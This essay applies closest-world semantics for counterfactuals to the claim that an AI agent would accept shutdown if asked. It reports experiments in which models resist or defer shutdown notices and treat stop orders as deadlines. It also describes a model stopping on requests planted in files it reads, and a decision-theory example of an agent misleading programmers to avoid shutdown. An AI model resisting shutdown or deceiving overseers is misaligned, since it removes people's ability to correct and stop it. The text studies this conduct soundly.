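# Closest-world semantics for claims about what an AI system would do

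## What "the system would accept shutdown if asked" means

A disposition is a property that concerns how a thing would respond to something, whether or not that ever happens. A wine glass is fragile even while it sits untouched in a cupboard. People also ascribe dispositions to AI systems. For example, they say that an AI agent, a program that uses tools to carry out tasks on its own, would accept shutdown if asked. This matters to anyone who has to run the agent. Often nobody has asked it to shut down, yet the claim is still supposed to be true or false of it today.

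A disposition's stimulus is the condition that triggers it, and its response is what the thing then does. Here the stimulus is a request to shut down and the response is shutting down. The sentence linking them ("if an operator asked the agent to shut down, it would accept") is a counterfactual, a conditional of the form "if A were the case, C would be the case", where A is the antecedent and C is the consequent. The name is slightly misleading, because the antecedent may well be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of someone who argues that Jones ingested arsenic by remarking that if he had, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now.

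The puzzle is what could make the shutdown sentence true when nobody made the request. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis used possible worlds to work out what is still the most popular answer in philosophy. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone, and the actual world is the way they did go. An A-world is a world where A is true. Roughly, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in the A-worlds most like the actual one. Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973; electronic edition 2013) begins with the sentence "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over." He takes it to mean that kangaroos topple over in any state of affairs where they have no tails and which resembles ours as much as their having no tails permits.

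### Five worlds

The rows list the actual world, where nobody asks a particular AI agent to shut down today, and four other worlds, ordered from nearest to farthest.

| World | What happens today | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| w0 (actual) | No fault, no request | Carries on |
| w1 | An operator asks it to shut down during routine maintenance | Accepts |
| w3 | An operator asks while a task is unfinished | Refuses |
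| w4 | An operator asks while a task is unfinished, and tells it that shutdown has priority | Accepts |
| w2 | An operator asks because the agent has developed a fault | Refuses |

Only w3 and w4 contain an unfinished task, and only w2 contains a fault. The order is a stipulation for now, and what could justify it is a separate question. Let A be "an operator asks the agent to shut down" and C be "the agent accepts". The claim is then A > C, Stalnaker's notation for "if A were the case, C would be the case".

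### Why the plainer readings fail

The material conditional of elementary logic is true whenever its antecedent is false or its consequent is true. Nobody asks in w0, so on this reading "if asked, it accepts" is true, but so are "if asked, it refuses" and every other claim about what the agent does when asked. Even a program with no shutdown function would satisfy "if asked, it accepts" as long as nobody asked it to shut down.

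In *A Theory of Conditionals*, Stalnaker (1968) gives the example of a true-or-false opinion survey with the statement "If the Chinese enter the Vietnam conflict, the United States will use nuclear weapons." Being confident that the Chinese will stay out is no reason to mark the statement true.

Early attempts to define dispositions had the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) recounts that Rudolf Carnap proposed that if a thing goes into water, then it is soluble exactly when it dissolves. With a material "if", this rule determines whether things that have gone into water are soluble but leaves the question open for everything else, a gap Carnap accepted. For shutdown, the gap would include most of the cases of interest, since it contains every agent that has never been asked to shut down.

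Reading the claim as a strict conditional makes it too strong. A strict conditional is true when C holds at every accessible A-world, where "accessible" means possible in whatever sense the conversation has in view. If all five worlds are accessible, the refusals in w2 and w3 each make the claim false, and a single refusal in even a very unusual world would be enough. Hardly any ordinary counterfactual would be true on this reading. For example, "if the match were struck, it would light" would be false because there are possible worlds where the match is struck without oxygen.

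No fixed set of accessible worlds will do, even one shrunk to exclude the silly exceptions, as Lewis argued in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*. The five worlds show why. For "it would accept if asked" to be true, the set must leave out w3. But it also seems right that the agent would refuse if asked with a task unfinished, and only w3 could make that true non-vacuously. If the set leaves out w3 but includes w4, it follows that the agent would accept in mid-task. If the set includes no world with a mid-task request, the claims that the agent would accept in mid-task and that it would refuse are both true, simply because there is no counterexample to either.

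Lewis concluded that the counterfactual is "variably strict", meaning that the antecedent determines how much the worlds one considers may differ from the actual one. He can ignore worlds with a different law of gravity when considering what would have happened if he had let go of his pen, but not when considering what would happen if the planets travelled in spirals.

### Stalnaker's selected world

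Following a suggestion by Frank Ramsey, Stalnaker first proposed that people decide whether to believe a conditional by adding the antecedent to their beliefs, adjusting those beliefs to keep them consistent, and seeing whether the consequent is then true. People with different beliefs will get different results from this test. To define when a conditional is true, he replaced the beliefs with a possible world where the antecedent is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual world.

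Formally, a selection function f takes an antecedent and a world and returns a world. A > C is true at a world w exactly when C is true at f(A, w). The function has to meet four conditions:

1. A is true at f(A, w).
2. f(A, w) is the "absurd world", where everything is true including contradictions, only if A is impossible from the standpoint of w.
3. If A is already true at w, then f(A, w) is w itself.
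4. If B is true at f(B′, w) and B′ is true at f(B, w), then f(B, w) and f(B′, w) are the same world.

In the example, f(A, w0) is w1. The agent accepts shutdown in w1, so "the agent would accept shutdown if asked" is true in the actual world.

Condition 4, the least obvious, keeps separate selections consistent with a single ranking. The operator in w1 doesn't mention priority, so w1 is also a world where someone asks without mentioning priority. The function must therefore return w1, not w3, for that longer antecedent too.

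Under condition 3, if the day had gone as in w2, the nearest world with a request would have been w2 itself, and "it would accept if asked" would have been false. Actually asking the system therefore settles whether the claim is true on that occasion.

On this semantics, "the system would shut down if asked" can be true even if the request doesn't cause the shutdown. Stalnaker intended this. In his example, a survey respondent who thinks the United States will inevitably use nuclear weapons marks "If the Chinese enter the Vietnam conflict, the United States will use nuclear weapons" as true, though she sees no connection between the two events. Likewise, an agent that a timer shuts down at noon every day would shut down at noon if someone asked it to.

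To say that the request makes the difference, we need a second counterfactual, that the agent would not have shut down without the request. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, defined causal dependence between events by such a pair of counterfactuals. The second is automatically true for the agent in w0, because nobody asks it to shut down and it does not.

Facts about the actual world can also be evidence about unreal situations. Stalnaker wonders what would have happened if he had asked his boss for a raise yesterday. The world he has in mind shares our history up to yesterday and contains the same boss, with the same habits and dispositions. So watching the boss deal with someone else's request, or asking the secretary about the boss's mood, provides relevant but inconclusive evidence.

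### Lewis's ordering

Lewis dropped the selection function and worked directly with a similarity ordering, a ranking of worlds by how close they are to the actual one. He put two formal constraints on it: any two worlds are comparable, though they may tie, and the actual world is closer to itself than any other world is. His truth condition has two clauses. A > C is true at w if and only if

- there are no A-worlds, or
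- some A-world where C holds is closer to w than any A-world where C does not hold.

Less formally, having A with C takes a smaller departure from actuality than having A without C. The agent is asked and accepts in w1, which is closer than w2 and w3, where it is asked and refuses. So the claim is true, as it was on Stalnaker's account. The clause about there being no A-worlds makes every conditional with an impossible antecedent true. For example, it is true that the agent would accept if an operator both asked and did not ask, and also true that it would refuse. Stalnaker's absurd world gives the same result.

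Lewis thought it hopeless to change only the antecedent and hold everything else fixed. A world where Caesar did not cross the Rubicon would also differ from ours in the orders given in his camp that day. Similarly, a world where an operator asks the agent to shut down also differs from w0 in what the operator typed, what the logs contain, and presumably her reasons for asking. Other facts must change along with the antecedent, and the closeness ordering determines which change first.

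Similarity is vague. Lewis replied that counterfactuals are vague too, and that an analysis can state a definite relation between two vague notions.

### Where the two accounts part

With finitely many worlds and no ties, the choice between them makes no difference. Lewis's *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals* (1981) gives a condition for the finite case that both men could accept: A > C is true when C holds at every closest A-world. The agent's five worlds are such a case. The disagreements arise when there are ties or infinitely many worlds.

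Suppose w1 and w3 were equally close. Stalnaker's function must return a single world, an assumption known as uniqueness, but Lewis allows ties. In his example, we suppose that the composers Bizet and Verdi were compatriots. A world where both are French may be just as close as one where both are Italian. If w1 and w3 are tied, Lewis counts both "it would accept if asked" and "it would refuse if asked" as false. It is still true that the system might accept and that it might refuse, because Lewis defines "if A, it might be that C" as the denial of "if A, it would be that not C".

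Stalnaker's account, by contrast, makes every instance of conditional excluded middle true: either C would be the case if A were, or not-C would be. He later treated apparent ties as indeterminacy. Our usage leaves open several rankings of worlds, each of which breaks the tie in some way. "It would accept" is then true on some rankings and false on others, while "it would accept or it would refuse" is true on all of them. Lewis pointed out that a counterfactual is true on his semantics exactly when it is true on Stalnaker's however the ties are broken. The two accounts therefore agree on which shutdown claims are determinately true, but some of the other claims are false on Lewis's account and indeterminate on Stalnaker's.

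The difference between Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts matters when somebody denies a claim. If an evaluator reports that it is not the case that the agent would accept shutdown if asked, then on Stalnaker's account she is predicting that it would refuse. On Lewis's account her report is weaker. It is true even if the closest worlds where the agent is asked are tied, with the agent accepting in some and refusing in others.

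Ordinary speech gives Stalnaker some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* notes that "no one would decline if they were invited" sounds equivalent to "everyone would not decline if they were invited", as his principle predicts. His main difficulty is the word "might". If there is only ever one selected world, Lewis's definition makes "might" and "would" equivalent, so Stalnaker instead reads "might" as a remark about what the speaker's knowledge leaves open. The dispute continues, and some of the best evidence comes from judgments about coins that nobody tosses, which bear on systems that answer at random.

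The other disagreement is over the limit assumption, according to which one cannot keep finding closer A-worlds forever. Lewis asks us to suppose that he is over seven feet tall. For any world where he is, there is another where he exceeds seven feet by half as much. His height there is closer to his actual height, so there may be no closest world.

The same problem can arise in the shutdown case. Suppose the last moment for the request was exactly noon, and we ask what the agent would have done if it had arrived after noon. If every fraction of a second counts towards closeness, no world is closest, because for any arrival time after noon there is an earlier one that is still after noon. The simple formula about "every closest A-world" then makes any consequent true, so it is true both that the agent would accept and that it would refuse. Lewis's official condition avoids this because it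 isn't defined in terms of a closest world.

Stalnaker answered that in most contexts such tiny differences do not count towards similarity. John Pollock and Hans Herzberger raised a sharper objection to Lewis. Suppose a world always counts as more similar the closer its request is to noon. Then if a request had come after noon, it would have come within half a second of noon, within a third of a second, and so on without end. Together these claims imply that a request after noon would have come no later than noon. This is a real problem for Lewis, but only where differences of every size matter, which is rarely the case for a system that records requests to the nearest millisecond.

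### How extra detail flips the verdict

The ordering has its most useful consequence when the antecedent grows. Take three claims about the same agent on the same day:

- If an operator asked it to shut down, it would accept.
- If an operator asked it to shut down with a task unfinished, it would refuse.
- If an operator asked it to shut down with a task unfinished and told it that shutdown has priority, it would accept.

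All three claims are true in w0. The nearest world with a shutdown request is w1, where the agent accepts. The nearest world with a request and an unfinished task is w3, where it refuses. The nearest world with a request, an unfinished task and the remark about priority is w4, where it accepts. The claims don't contradict each other because each is about a different world.

Philosophers call such a run a Sobel sequence, after Howard Sobel. In one of Lewis's examples, nothing bad would have happened if he had neglected his duty, but something bad would have happened if you had neglected yours too. If both of you had neglected your duties but someone else had done much more than duty required, again nothing bad would have happened. Stalnaker gave a shorter example, in which a match would light if struck, but not if it were struck after a night in water.

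A true counterfactual can become false when a condition is added to its antecedent. Showing that the agent would accept shutdown if asked does not show that it would accept if asked in the middle of a task or when it has a fault.

Chaining counterfactuals is no safer. If the agent had developed a fault, an operator would have asked it to shut down. This is true because the only world with a fault is w2, which contains a request. If an operator had asked, the agent would have accepted, as it does in w1. But it is false that the agent would have accepted if it had developed a fault, because it refuses in w2. The inference fails because the closest world with a fault is more distant than the closest world with a request. An assurance built from separately checked conditionals can fail in the same way.

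Contraposition, which swaps the two parts of a conditional and negates both, is also unreliable. If an operator had asked, the agent would have been free of faults (the relevant world is again w1). It does not follow that if the agent had a fault, no operator would have asked.

Some philosophers think this gives too much weight to appearances. *Sobel-esque Sequences* (Sennet and Fisher 2026) reports general agreement that sequences of this kind sound fine in the order given. Even Alan Hájek, who holds that the counterfactuals in the paper's example are false, accepts that. The reverse order sounds distinctly worse: "If asked with a task unfinished, it would refuse. But if asked, it would accept." This is odd if both sentences are true.

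Defenders of the strict conditional, among them Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies, attribute the difference to a change of context. Suppose at first only w0 and w1 are accessible, so "it would accept if asked" is true. Mentioning an unfinished task makes hearers treat w3 as accessible too, and "it would refuse if asked with a task unfinished" is true of the enlarged set. Because w3 remains accessible, a speaker who then repeats "it would accept if asked" says something false.

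This explanation is neat, and it shows why reading a safety claim out of context is risky. The same words may have been true before someone mentioned unfinished tasks and false afterwards. But the explanation still needs the similarity ordering. Strict theorists have to explain why hearers who widen the set admit w3 and not w4, which also contains a request and an unfinished task. If hearers admitted both, "it would refuse" would be false. Several strict theorists answer that hearers add only the most similar worlds. Either way, someone has to say which worlds are close, and Lewis and Stalnaker at least make that question explicit.

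### From the counterfactual back to the disposition

People wanted to know about the agent, but the verdicts so far have been about conditionals. The simple conditional analysis connects the two. On this analysis, a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus exactly when it would give that response if it underwent the stimulus. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed it. Many philosophers now think it needs revising, because a request might change the system as it arrives, and something else might block or imitate the response. But even its critics have to explain why dispositions and counterfactuals are so closely connected.

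The analysis requires a stimulus and a response, which everyday words for dispositions seldom specify. "Fragile" leaves open whether twisting counts as well as striking, and whether a clean break in two counts as well as shattering. "Obedient" and "safe to switch off" have the same problem. In later work, Lewis therefore recommended first replacing the everyday word with a disposition to give a specified response to a specified stimulus, and then analyzing that disposition with a counterfactual.

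On this analysis, the agent in w0 is disposed to accept shutdown when asked, but also to refuse when the request arrives with a task unfinished. It has both dispositions even on a day when nobody asks it anything. An operator who knows only about the first will be surprised if she asks in the middle of a task.

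## Writing the claim precisely enough to judge

"The system would accept shutdown if asked" doesn't specify which system is meant, at what time, who asks and how, or what counts as accepting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a disposition canonical when its description spells out both the stimulus and the response, as in "the disposition to break in response to being struck". Lewis gives the general form in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997): "x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s."

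Filling in s and r takes some care. In Lewis's example, a poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it without the antidote, not simply anyone who swallows it.

People usually write "today" for t or leave it out, but an agent's dispositions can change within a session as its conversation grows. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests at various points in recorded sessions of software work and observed how seven models responded. On the command-line tasks of the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark, the model Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 21.6% of requests in the first tenth of the session and 2.9% in the last tenth. On the bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V4 Pro's noncompliance rose from 1.6% in the first tenth to 6.1% in the last.

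### Which system

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin consider what to substitute for x. A language model has at its core a function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for each token that might come next. Everything around this function is scaffolding, including the procedure that picks a token from the scores, the developer's hidden instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, and any software that acts on the output. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with this function alone and treat the scaffolding as background conditions, because researchers routinely vary the scaffolding when they evaluate models.

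They admit that this is largely a convention, and offer a "fixed point" rule for choosing one. To the extent that evaluators keep a piece of scaffolding the same across all their evaluations, it makes sense to count it as part of the model. When the scaffolding becomes very complex, as in systems that chain many model calls together, they would call the result a new model.

The bare function is an awkward choice for a claim about shutdown, because it returns some scores and finishes, leaving nothing to shut down. An operator wants to stop an agent, which also has tools, instructions and a loop that keeps calling the function. A claim about the weights alone needs to specify a different response, such as giving a high score to the tokens of a stop command.

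Under the fixed point rule, two people can also reach different answers about the same product. Suppose the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contains the line "shutdown requests take priority over your task". A company that runs and tests its agent only with this prompt should count the line as part of x, and can perhaps say that its agent is disposed to accept shutdown mid-task. A researcher comparing ten system prompts should say only that the model would accept shutdown if its prompt contained that line and someone asked it to shut down. In w4 of the running example, the operator tells the agent that shutdown has priority, so the remark is part of the stimulus. The boundary of x also matters when a filter or monitor interferes with a request.

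### Being able to accept

Harding and Sharadin analyze abilities, which are easy to confuse with the disposition at issue here. On their account, roughly, a model is able to do whatever it would reliably succeed at if it "tried". More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions in which the model succeeds, across a range of test questions, whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task.

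One proposed behavioural test for "trying" is that changes to the input that matter to the task should change the output, and changes that don't matter should not. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever he asks, then asks for 23 + 34, and the model answers 57. The answer is correct, but the model was not trying to add. If he changes 23 to 24, it will presumably still answer 57.

Their evaluation protocol discards the outputs where the model did not try and judges the model on the rest. For shutdown requests, this would discard the refusals, so an agent that refused nearly every request could still count as able to shut down, as long as it succeeded whenever it tried. Ability also requires only that some favourable background conditions exist, whereas "it would accept if asked" concerns the closest worlds where someone asks. In w3 the agent is presumably able to stop, but it refuses.

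Harding and Sharadin distinguish a model's ability from its propensity to try. They use this distinction to explain the effect of training on human preferences, which leaves the model able to produce hate speech but much less likely to try. Accepting shutdown is a matter of propensity, so a capability test showing that an agent knows how to end its own process is weak evidence about whether it would do so when its operator asked.

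### What counts as accepting

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the most demanding definition. Under its definition, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them, and it tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It also preserves their ability to correct it, including when it builds other agents. The stimulus is any attempt to turn the agent off, whether or not anyone asks it to shut down, and tolerating the attempt is a sufficient response.

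Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, wants agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replaces the button with any kind of shutdown request. He also drops the ban on causing requests, since he sees nothing obviously wrong with an agent that encourages its own shutdown when it would otherwise cause a catastrophe. He makes the whole definition relative to the circumstances, C, because people may want different shutdown behaviour in different circumstances. He is interested in the C where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

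All three definitions list "does not prevent the request" separately from "shuts down". They need both conditions because the counterfactual "if asked, it would accept" concerns only worlds where the request gets through. An agent that talked its operators out of ever asking could still satisfy that counterfactual. Biyani and colleagues concede that such an agent would score as fully compliant on their tests.

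A theorem by Soares and colleagues shows how this can happen. In their model, the agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. If they have not, the agent receives its normal utility. If they have, it receives utility H for shutting down and less for carrying on, so it always shuts down after a press.

Now suppose that if the agent behaves normally, there is a 50% chance of a press, and it earns 10 if there is none. It could instead mislead the programmers, which costs it 1 unit of utility when there is no press but cuts the chance of a press to 10%. If H is 2, the expected utilities are:

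- behaving normally: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6
- misleading the programmers: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3

So the agent misleads them, as it will whenever H is below v − pχ/δ. Here v is what it earns without a press after misleading them, χ is how much misleading them reduces those earnings, p is the chance of no press if it behaves normally, and δ is how much misleading them raises that chance. In this example the threshold is 9 − 0.5 × 1/0.4, or 7.75. If H is too high, the agent instead has an incentive to get the button pressed. Setting H to the most the agent could earn without a press, which is 10 here, removes both incentives in this simple model. But "if the programmers pressed the button, it would shut down" is true at all these values of H, including those where the agent deceives people to prevent a press.

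Non-prevention therefore needs its own counterfactual, with an earlier stimulus, such as learning that an operator is about to ask. Thornley models the possible responses as three actions: Leave the button alone, Prevent (lower the probability of a press) and Cause (raise it). He also covers everything with a single conditional, defining an agent as "shutdownable" if it shuts down when we want it to. The stimulus is then our wish, which comes before the press, so an agent that blocks the button fails. However, the claim now also depends on things outside the agent, such as whether the operators can reach the button.

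Another question about r is whether it matters how the agent comes to stop. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis describes a man who hates styrofoam, an example he credits roughly to Daniel Nolan. Whenever the man hears someone strike a styrofoam dish, he comes and tears it apart. The dish ends up broken if struck, but not by the usual process, and Lewis has no idea whether calling it fragile would be false or merely misleading. He has no doubt that HIV is a lethal virus, even though other pathogens kill the patient. "Accepts shutdown" seems to be like "fragile". If an agent ignores a request and a supervising program kills it a minute later, the agent did not accept shutdown. But it can be switched off, and for some purposes that is all an operator needs.

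An agent's words are a poor guide to whether it has accepted a request to stop. Biyani and colleagues let agents formally terminate, defer, reject, or ask to have the request's signature checked. Of the non-compliant responses they annotated from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions, 18.5% agreed to stop but registered a deferral. On SWE-bench, only 17% of the non-compliant responses registered a deferral or a rejection, and most of the others simply issued the next command. Even a "terminate" response is only an output and does not establish that the process would stay stopped.

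### What counts as being asked

A request can be sent without arriving, and it can arrive without the agent understanding it. Neither failure can happen in the model of Soares and colleagues, because a button press is defined as something the agent observes. Thornley's button transmits a signal, which might not reach the agent.

With language models, the harder part is whether the model understood the request. Biyani and colleagues told the model Kimi K3 that it had used 95% of its token budget and must terminate immediately. It wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget", treating the instruction to stop as a deadline. This is a refusal if s is "receives a request", but it may be no evidence against the claim if s is "understands that someone is asking it to stop".

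"Understands" is risky because someone can later explain away almost any refusal as a misunderstanding. "Sent" makes the agent responsible for network failures. "Received" is usually best for an operator, because she can check what text reached the agent but not how the agent interpreted it.

It also matters whether the agent can verify who is asking. In their main runs, Biyani and colleagues told the agents who the trusted operator was and gave them a protocol for verifying her signature. In other runs, the request arrived as plain text without the protocol. On Terminal-Bench 2, non-compliance was higher without the protocol, at 23.0% compared with 0% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 47.5% compared with 11.7% for Qwen. Doubt about the sender does not explain all non-compliance, since 60.8% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine.

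An agent can also be too willing to shut down. When the researchers planted a shutdown request in files and query results that the agent read during its task, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 runs and Qwen in none. If the stimulus s is "reads a request to shut down", Gemini does well, but anyone who can edit a file it reads can usually stop it. The stimulus should therefore be a request from someone with the authority to make it, and the agent should have some way to check that authority.

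### One experiment, several stimuli

The best-known data on shutdown come from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research. As Thorstad describes the experiment, they gave thirteen models a series of math problems, and the models ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next use of the command would run a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted most often.

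Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes a similar experiment that Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 1,000 runs per wording and a stricter standard, counting anything other than immediately running the command as non-compliance, even a quick look at a file.

| What the model was told | Schlatter and colleagues (2026): resisted | Google DeepMind (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro: did not comply at once |
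|---|---|---|
| Only that the next command would shut it down | 88–95% (o3, GPT-5, Grok 4) | 93% |
| Also, in advance, to allow shutdown | GPT-5 0%, o3 2%, Grok 4 72% | 16% |
| Also that this holds even if it interferes with the task | Grok 4 67% | not tested |
| Also that shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | Grok 4 2% | 0% |
| Also that the model will be wiped and replaced | not tested | 0% |

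In the top row, the model has a task to finish and learns that a shutdown is coming, but nobody has asked it to accept the shutdown. Those rates are evidence for "if it learned that shutdown was imminent, it would try to avoid it", not for the claim about asking. The second row is much closer to that claim, and in it GPT-5 and o3 almost always comply, while Grok 4 usually does not. Thorstad remarks that the problem lies largely with one model out of thirteen. That is fair when the models have been told to allow shutdown, but when they were only given notice of it, o3 and GPT-5 also resisted nearly every time.

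The wording that brought Gemini to full compliance also included an instruction to keep running the command. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently because it treated doing nothing as the way to accept shutdown. The same wording eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs. When the researchers restored the original instructions but announced the shutdown only after the models had submitted their answers, all three complied every time.

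They concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a drive to survive, though they did not rule out a mild preference for survival. They also tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment and found them less effective than their own. So even "tell it that shutdown has priority" covers several prompts with different results. It is also unclear whether Gemini always interpreted the notice as a real shutdown. In 89% of the runs where it failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its output raised the possibility that the message was part of the challenge.

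A commenter on the post preferred a different explanation, that the models see that avoiding shutdown would help them finish but give explicit instructions more weight. Both explanations fit the rates in the table, but they have different implications for what a model would do in a situation that its instructions don't cover. This experiment was not designed to test that separate counterfactual.

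Thorstad objects that nothing harmful was at stake in the math task, so we can learn little from the results about circumstances where carrying on would be catastrophic. He is right, but this applies equally to the reassuring results. As the Sobel sequences showed, adding a condition to the antecedent can reverse the verdict, so full compliance during the math task does not establish compliance in an emergency.

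More recent models do better, although the wording still matters. In the October 2026 results of Biyani and colleagues, with signature checks available, overall non-compliance across the seven models was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% on SWE-chat. On SWE-chat, the rate was 0.3% when the message announced that the requesting team had cancelled the task. It was highest for the plainest message, "Stop now, please. Do not continue with the task.", at 2.7% overall and 18.2% for Qwen.

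### The claim about the agent, filled in

Lewis's form has no slot for circumstances, but they can go into the stimulus. For the agent that nobody asks to shut down today, the slots might read:

| Slot | Filled in |
|---|---|
| x, the system | The agent as the company runs it: weights, tools, the loop that calls the model, and a system prompt that does not mention shutdown |
| t, the time | Noon today |
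| s, the stimulus | A shutdown request from an authorised operator appears in the agent's context, and the agent can verify the sender |
| C, the circumstances | Unrestricted |
| r, the response | After at most a signature check, the agent does no more work on any task and ends its own process |

Suppose the requests in w1 to w4 all arrive at noon and fit this description, and "accepts" in those worlds means r. The claim is then true in w0, because the agent gives response r in w1, the nearest world with such a request. The claim is false if C is "a task is unfinished", which makes w3 the nearest world, or "the agent has a fault", which makes w2 the nearest.

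Non-prevention needs a second entry with the same x and t. Its stimulus is that the agent learns an operator is about to ask, and its response is that the agent does nothing to make the request less likely. We can't tell from the five worlds whether this claim is true, because their descriptions leave out what the agent knew before the request arrived.

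## Choosing which worlds count as closest

So far we have only stipulated the order of the five worlds. Justifying it by everyday resemblance, the sense in which one town is more like another than like a third, runs into a problem that Kit Fine raised in 1975. Suppose President Nixon had pressed the button that launches America's nuclear missiles, and everything connected to it was working. Then there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses the button and the signal fails is much more like ours than a world in ruins is. If closeness were everyday resemblance, we would wrongly conclude that there would have been no war.

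The same thing happens with shutdown. In w0 the agent keeps running all afternoon. A world where an operator asks it to shut down and it refuses resembles w0 more than one where it complies, because the agent keeps running there too. Almost any running agent that nobody has asked to shut down would therefore count as disposed to refuse.

### Lewis's four criteria

In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) agreed with Fine that there would have been a war, but denied that counterfactuals depend on everyday resemblance. He started from counterfactuals we already know to be true and used them to work out which similarities matter.

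He assumed for the sake of argument that the laws of nature are deterministic, so that two worlds obeying the same laws are either exactly alike at all times or never exactly alike. A world where Nixon presses the button must then either break our laws somewhere or differ from ours all the way back. The world that Lewis wanted to come out closest matches ours perfectly until shortly before Nixon presses the button. Then there is a tiny "miracle", perhaps a few extra neurons firing in Nixon's brain, and he presses it. Everything afterwards follows our laws, and war breaks out. (A miracle here is an event that breaks our laws, not the laws of the world where it happens.)

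Three other worlds could count as closest instead of this one. The first contains no miracle, but its past differs from ours however far back one goes. In the second, another tiny miracle stops the signal on its way to the missiles, so there is no war. This world matches ours only approximately, because Nixon's fingerprint is on the button, a tape has recorded the click, and his gin bottle is emptier. In the third, an enormous miracle stops the signal and removes every trace, including the fingerprint, the recording and Nixon's memories, and from then on the world is exactly like ours.

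To make the world with the war closest, Lewis ranked four criteria, starting with the most important:

1. Avoid big and varied violations of law that occur in many places.
2. Make the region of perfect match as large as possible.
3. Avoid small, local violations of law.
4. Give approximate similarity little or no weight, even in matters we care about a great deal.

The world with the cover-up contains a big miracle, and the world with a different past has no period of perfect match with the actual world. The world where the signal dies has one more small miracle than the world with the war, and the extra miracle adds only approximate similarity to the actual world.

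### Holding the past fixed

This ordering also excludes most backtracking, which is reasoning from a supposed event to the different past that would have led to it. In an example Lewis borrowed from P. B. Downing, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel. Someone who backtracks would therefore reason that if Jim asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and then Jack would help.

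Lewis thought each conclusion was right in some contexts, because contexts resolve the vagueness of counterfactuals differently. Similarly, we can say that if Caesar had been in command in Korea, he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults, but we can't say both in the same context. Normally we hold the past fixed, so Jim would somehow overcome his pride and Jack would refuse. Someone who argues backwards can get her listeners to let the past vary for a while, and the phrase "would have to have" is often a sign that she has done so. For example, an engineer who says "if anyone had asked, there would have to have been a fault" is backtracking.

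Lewis thought a rule that the past stays fixed would work in most ordinary cases. He rejected it because it only covers suppositions about particular times and would make it impossible for the past to depend on the present, even in stories about time travel. Dorr (2006), in *The Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, adds that even with such a rule, we would still need to explain why we have this concept and not one with past and future swapped. Lewis's explanation was that events leave a great many traces, so it takes only a small miracle to depart from the actual course of history but a big one to get back to it.

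The closest world need not share our past right up to the moment of the supposed event. If a match that was actually lying a foot from its box at noon had been struck then, it would have started moving toward the box before noon. The operator in w1 also needs a moment to reach her keyboard and type.

To apply the criteria to the agent, we need to know when each world departs from w0. Suppose there is routine maintenance at noon in w0 too, but the operator sees no need for a shutdown. In w1 she changes her mind at 11:59. In w3 and w4 someone gives the agent a long task at 11:30. In w2 the agent develops a fault at 9:00, which shows up on the operators' dashboard but not in anything the agent reads. So w1 is closest, followed by w3, w4 and w2. The reason w3 is closer than w4 is that w4 needs a further small miracle to make the operator mention priority.

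Esteves (2025), in *A Logic of Stability*, defines a distance on which worlds are closer the later they diverge. A world is a sequence of events that either happen or don't, and two worlds are 1/2ⁿ apart if the first event on which they differ is the nth. If the fault is event 1, the task event 2, the request event 3 and the remark about priority event 4, then w1 is 1/8 from w0, w3 and w4 are 1/4 away, and w2 is 1/2 away. w3 and w4 tie because only the first difference counts.

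### Gretta's egg and two rival orderings

Lewis's explanation of the fixed past requires that a small miracle cannot bring a world back into line with ours. *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, by Elga, argued that it often can. Suppose Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it has cooked. If we took the state of the world at 8:05 and ran the laws of nature backwards, the egg would uncook and leap back into its shell. This requires such precise coordination that moving a few molecules in the pan would prevent it. If we ran that altered state backwards, the egg would stay in the pan, and Gretta would never have cracked it.

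The resulting world has one tiny miracle and matches ours perfectly from 8:05 onwards. Lewis's criteria give us no reason to think it more remote than a world where Gretta changes her mind just before 8:00. But it has a cooked egg in the pan, so we can no longer say that if she hadn't cracked the egg, there wouldn't have been one.

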